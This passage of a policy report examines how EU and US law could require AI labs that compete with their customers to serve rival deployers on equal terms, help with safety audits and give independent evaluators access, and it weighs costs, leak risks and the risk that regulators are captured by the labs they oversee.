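|---|---|---|---|
| Rival deployer buying the model | No AI-specific duty | No AI-specific duty | Bans on discrimination |
| Deployer having its product audited | Documents for all deployers, technical help for high-risk products | No AI-specific duty | Neutral bodies that check a lab's confidential records |
| Independent evaluator | Labs that sign the Code of Practice must use evaluators, but choose them | Disclosure in California and New York, audits in Illinois from 2028 | Federal audit requirements |
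| Competing lab testing the model | No duty | No duty | Safe harbours, if they cover competitors |

### Equal terms for rivals

In its March 2026 article on labs that compete with their customers, Brookings supports a rule that the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group, had recommended. Labs could still sell their own products, but they could not discriminate unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, are more specific. They would ban unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality. A lab also could not cut off a customer for competing with it elsewhere, or use a customer's data to copy its product. They compare this to the duties that lawmakers once placed on railways and telephone companies. (Ramzanali works at the Vanderbilt group, so the two articles are not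 entirely separate endorsements.)

The March article concedes that refusing access might not work today, because deployers can switch to another lab or to a cheap Chinese open-weight model. But it warns that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had almost 90 per cent of the business market at the end of 2025, are all moving into the same applications. If all three refused competitors access, deployers would have few good alternatives. Barnett would wait for evidence of harm before acting. Who is right depends partly on how much damage an unnecessary rule would do.

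A rule that compares customers only with one another would allow the price squeeze in the earlier example, where the lab charges every coding tool the same for the model but prices its own tool too low for rivals to match. Comparing customers with the lab's own product would catch it.

Besanson proposes both kinds of comparison. A lab would have to serve outside companies about as well as it serves its own product, and publish its response times, error rates and rate limits. For price, Besanson compares what rivals pay only with what customers that don't compete with the lab pay, so the squeeze would probably remain lawful. The quality rule has exceptions for abuse prevention, compliance requirements and volume discounts. It also tolerates small differences, partly because tests are noisy and partly because strict equality might discourage investment. Besanson suggests a tolerance of 0.10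 to 0.15 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, but does not derive it from the paper's model.

Besanson's fair-terms rule would also stop labs from punishing customers who use several suppliers. A further rule would require the owner of any product that chooses between tools for the user to record which tools were eligible, which one the product chose, and any commercial relationship that affected eligibility. Lawmakers could extend this rule to Grok Build, formerly Cursor, whose automatic model selection could favour SpaceX's own models. Besanson would also forbid a lab to keep steering users to its own service when a competitor's is objectively better. That would be much harder to enforce, because programmers often disagree about which model is better.

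These rules would apply to a lab only if four conditions held: products depend heavily on its model, the lab competes with its customers in several product categories, switching is costly, and there is evidence of discrimination. That evidence could be a measured quality gap above 0.1 or a score above 0.2 for tiered access. Besanson concludes that Google and OpenAI meet all four conditions. But nobody has published a measurement of either lab's quality gap, and Besanson's figures come from the formula that cannot produce them. Besanson's estimates for tiered access are 0.03 for Google and 0.04 for OpenAI. On the published evidence, the rules would not yet apply to either company.

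Neither the US nor the EU seems close to adopting such rules. According to Brookings, the US would need a new statute, which Congress was unlikely to pass in the political climate of early 2026. The EU's Digital Markets Act already bars the largest online platforms from favouring their own services in various ways, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI.

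Even a good non-discrimination rule would do little to help a rival with a safety audit. If the lab had never helped any customer with an audit, it could refuse to help the rival without discriminating.

### Documents and technical help for deployers

The EU's AI Act addresses this problem more directly. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must help those companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal duties.

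Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's architecture and parameter count, its acceptable-use policy, its maximum input length, and the type and origin of its training data. It does not list the results of safety tests. Article 53 requires the developer to keep those in a separate file, which the AI Office (the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules) and national authorities can request. Labs can also cite trade secrets as a reason to limit what they give deployers.

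A deployer can ask for additional information under the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that labs can use to show they comply with the Act. According to Freshfields, the deployer has to explain why it needs the information. The Code gives labs 14 days to respond, except in unusual circumstances. This deadline would help the rival whose hospitals choose a supplier within six weeks, but only if its auditor needs documents, because neither the Code nor Article 53 entitles the auditor to a version of the model without its safeguards.

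Article 25 requires labs to give more help when their models are used in high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The lab and the company that sells the system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the company needs to comply with the Act. A medical assistant that helps doctors with diagnosis would probably count as high-risk, but an ordinary code editor would not. Amendments in 2026 postponed most of the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028, so for now this duty mostly matters for deployers' planning.

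The amendments also specify in more detail what a provider must do when another company turns its ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". This is the closest the Act comes to giving a rival deployer's auditor the access it wants. But the provider has no such duty if it has clearly said that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

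The Act does not specify how much help a supplier must give. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) argues that a deployer's request should count only if it relates to a specific duty under the Act, and that deployers should be able to ask for more when the supplier's input has more influence on the product's risks. The medical assistant's auditor would then have a strong claim to information about failures, because the model produces most of what the assistant tells a doctor. But the rival could not rely on Article 25 to meet a hospital's own purchasing policy, because that policy isn't a duty under the Act.

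Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the deployer. A company that buys Claude through Amazon would ask Amazon for help, and Amazon would have to get the information from Anthropic. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25 barely covers this second step.

A more worrying proposal would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. Schnurr has a sensible reason, which is that a supplier may not know that someone has put its service into a medical product. But an integrated lab could use the same exemption to keep outside companies out of medicine while selling a medical assistant itself. Schnurr would withhold the exemption from a supplier that marketed its input for high-risk use or knowingly accepted such use. That protects existing customers, but not a rival that the lab turned away at the start. A duty to help with audits is therefore much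 weaker without a duty to supply. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, though the views are Schnurr's own.)

Schnurr's most useful idea for rivals is to have the lab show its sensitive records to a trusted, neutral third party, which would check them and report its conclusion to the deployer. The rival would see no incident reports, but the hospitals could still learn whether the lab had fixed every known dosing error. Contracts could provide for this under current law. A lab that rejected such an arrangement could not easily cite secrecy as its reason.

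A deployer that thinks a lab has broken the Act can complain to the Commission. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings and the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must let the deployer comment before deciding to close them. For a small company, this remedy is cheaper than suing the lab, though probably not quick.

### Access for independent evaluators

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act. The office can also investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and can fine a lab that denies them access. These powers became enforceable on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

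Access under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) can include source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state during a test. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the lab's employees have. It can also order the lab to switch off logging that would track what the evaluators do, which should make it harder for the lab to learn the tests.

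The Commission selects the experts through an open call, from a standing list, or from its scientific panel. The lab can object only if it thinks they lack the required independence or expertise. In judging independence, the Commission must consider any contracts an expert had with an AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the Commission would have to decide whether these disqualify it. A strict approach would avoid conflicts of interest but could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators.

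Independent evaluators can't use Article 92 to demand access themselves, and an expert the Commission appoints must keep the lab's confidential information secret. The public could therefore learn very little even from an excellent evaluation. Article 92 may also not cover a model like the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, because the Act generally excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

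The Code of Practice covers more routine testing. Labs that sign it must have qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises. They must give these evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's activations, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards. A lab is exempt if it has shown that the model is about as safe as an existing one, or if it can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. A lab that offered terms no serious evaluator would accept might try to claim the second exemption, and the AI Office would have to decide whether its efforts were reasonable.

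Under the Code, the lab still picks the evaluator. But the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires the lab to explain its choice in a report to the AI Office and to describe the access and resources it gave to its own testers and to outside testers. Officials could then see if, for example, the lab's staff had two months with the model and outside testers had three days. The AI Office receives this report without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

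The chapter says that evaluators should keep control over publishing their findings, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. Labs usually help write those obligations, so this exception could take away much of that control.

The Code gives evaluators more protection after a model's release. Labs must give enough evaluators free access for research into systemic risks, and must not retaliate legally or technically against those who follow the rules, such as those against deliberately disrupting the service or misusing people's data. The ban on technical retaliation should cover closing their accounts. A lab's disclosure policy normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

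Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code, while Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other adequate way. The Code also says that protecting employees who tell the authorities about systemic risks is a sign of a healthy safety culture. METR is not an authority, so that protection might not cover a researcher who shared the same information with METR.

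US law requires much less. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework and disclose how much they involved outside evaluators. A developer that involved none can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Neither law requires an outside audit, but an Illinois law will from 2028.

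Goyal and colleagues note that some federal bills would require audits of frontier AI companies. The effect of such a law would depend on who chose the auditor, who decided how much access was necessary, and who controlled publication. A law that left all three decisions to the lab would mostly make current practice mandatory. The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. In September President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies.

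A competing lab gains almost nothing from any of these rules. It would fail most tests of an evaluator's independence, so it would need the model owner's permission or a safe harbour that covers competitors.

### Compliance costs, leaks and unsafe customers

Helping one deployer with an audit costs a large lab little, but helping all of them might be expensive. Suppose a lab has 300,000 business customers and one in a thousand sells a high-risk product. If each of those 300 needs 20 hours of staff time a year, the lab needs 6,000 hours, the work of roughly three or four full-time employees. If each instead wants a customised test that takes 200 hours, the lab needs more than 30 employees. Schnurr warns that a flood of broad requests could also delay the legitimate ones. Standard documents, which Schnurr recommends, would keep staffing closer to the lower figure, and the lab could charge a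 reasonable fee for unusual requests.

Schnurr also warns that uncertain or excessive duties may lead suppliers to stop selling to high-risk businesses altogether. Medicine would then lose useful products because of rules meant to make them safer. A regulator could reduce this risk by publishing examples of what counts as sufficient help, so that a lab could estimate its costs before signing a contract.

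Labs also worry that outsiders will leak their secrets or use them. Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary API access can let people infer a model's characteristics, extract some of its training data or distill it. Access to weights is much more dangerous because a single copy could permanently end the lab's control of the model. The Commission's power to switch off logging complicates security, since the logs that reveal an evaluator's tests might also reveal a theft. A separate body could keep the logs and open them only after a suspected breach.

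Secrecy is a better reason to limit the form of access than to refuse it. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms. They also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly, though an auditor would then need a way to check that the summary was accurate.

A duty to supply rivals raises a different problem because some customers are dangerous or dishonest. Brookings reports that in January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor to help develop its own model. A sensible non-discrimination rule would allow that block while protecting Cursor's other users. The rule would have been harder to apply to OpenAI's notice to Cursor, because OpenAI based the notice on what Cursor's new owner had done elsewhere.

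Words such as "unjust" and "unreasonable" allow for these cases, but they could also lead to long disputes. People could get hurt in the meantime if a lab has to prove that a customer is dangerous before suspending it. But if the customer has to prove its innocence before regaining access, it could go out of business while waiting for a decision. A law could let labs suspend access immediately but require written reasons and an independent review within days. The reviewer could ask whether the lab would have tolerated the same conduct in its own product.

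### Who would control the regulator

Rules meant to restrain labs may protect them from competition, since start-ups find compulsory audits much harder to afford. Large labs also have the staff to take part in consultations, and regulators may depend on them for technical advice. Lawmakers can limit these advantages by applying the most expensive duties only to the largest developers, as California does with many of its requirements, and by giving deployers and evaluators a formal role in writing the standards. The labs' support for a rule is weak evidence that it would mainly benefit them, since they might also support it out of fear that competitors will be careless.

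Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of US public companies. It would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would keep a lab from choosing whichever auditor asked the fewest questions. But political appointees could influence the standards, and slow accreditation could worsen the shortage of auditors.

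Government testing also has problems. The US evaluator is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026 the Associated Press reported (via ABC News) that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that CAISSI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there.

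Critics fear that officials will change or suppress findings that would embarrass the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money. The report gives no example of an altered finding, but outsiders could not easily detect one because the centre has stopped publishing its results.

The EU's system is also vulnerable, since the Commission decides when to investigate, chooses the experts and controls much of what the public learns. A law could reduce dependence on one government by giving several accredited evaluators their own right of access and letting them publish after a deadline. If CAISSI said nothing about a dangerous model, another evaluator could still test it and report the result.
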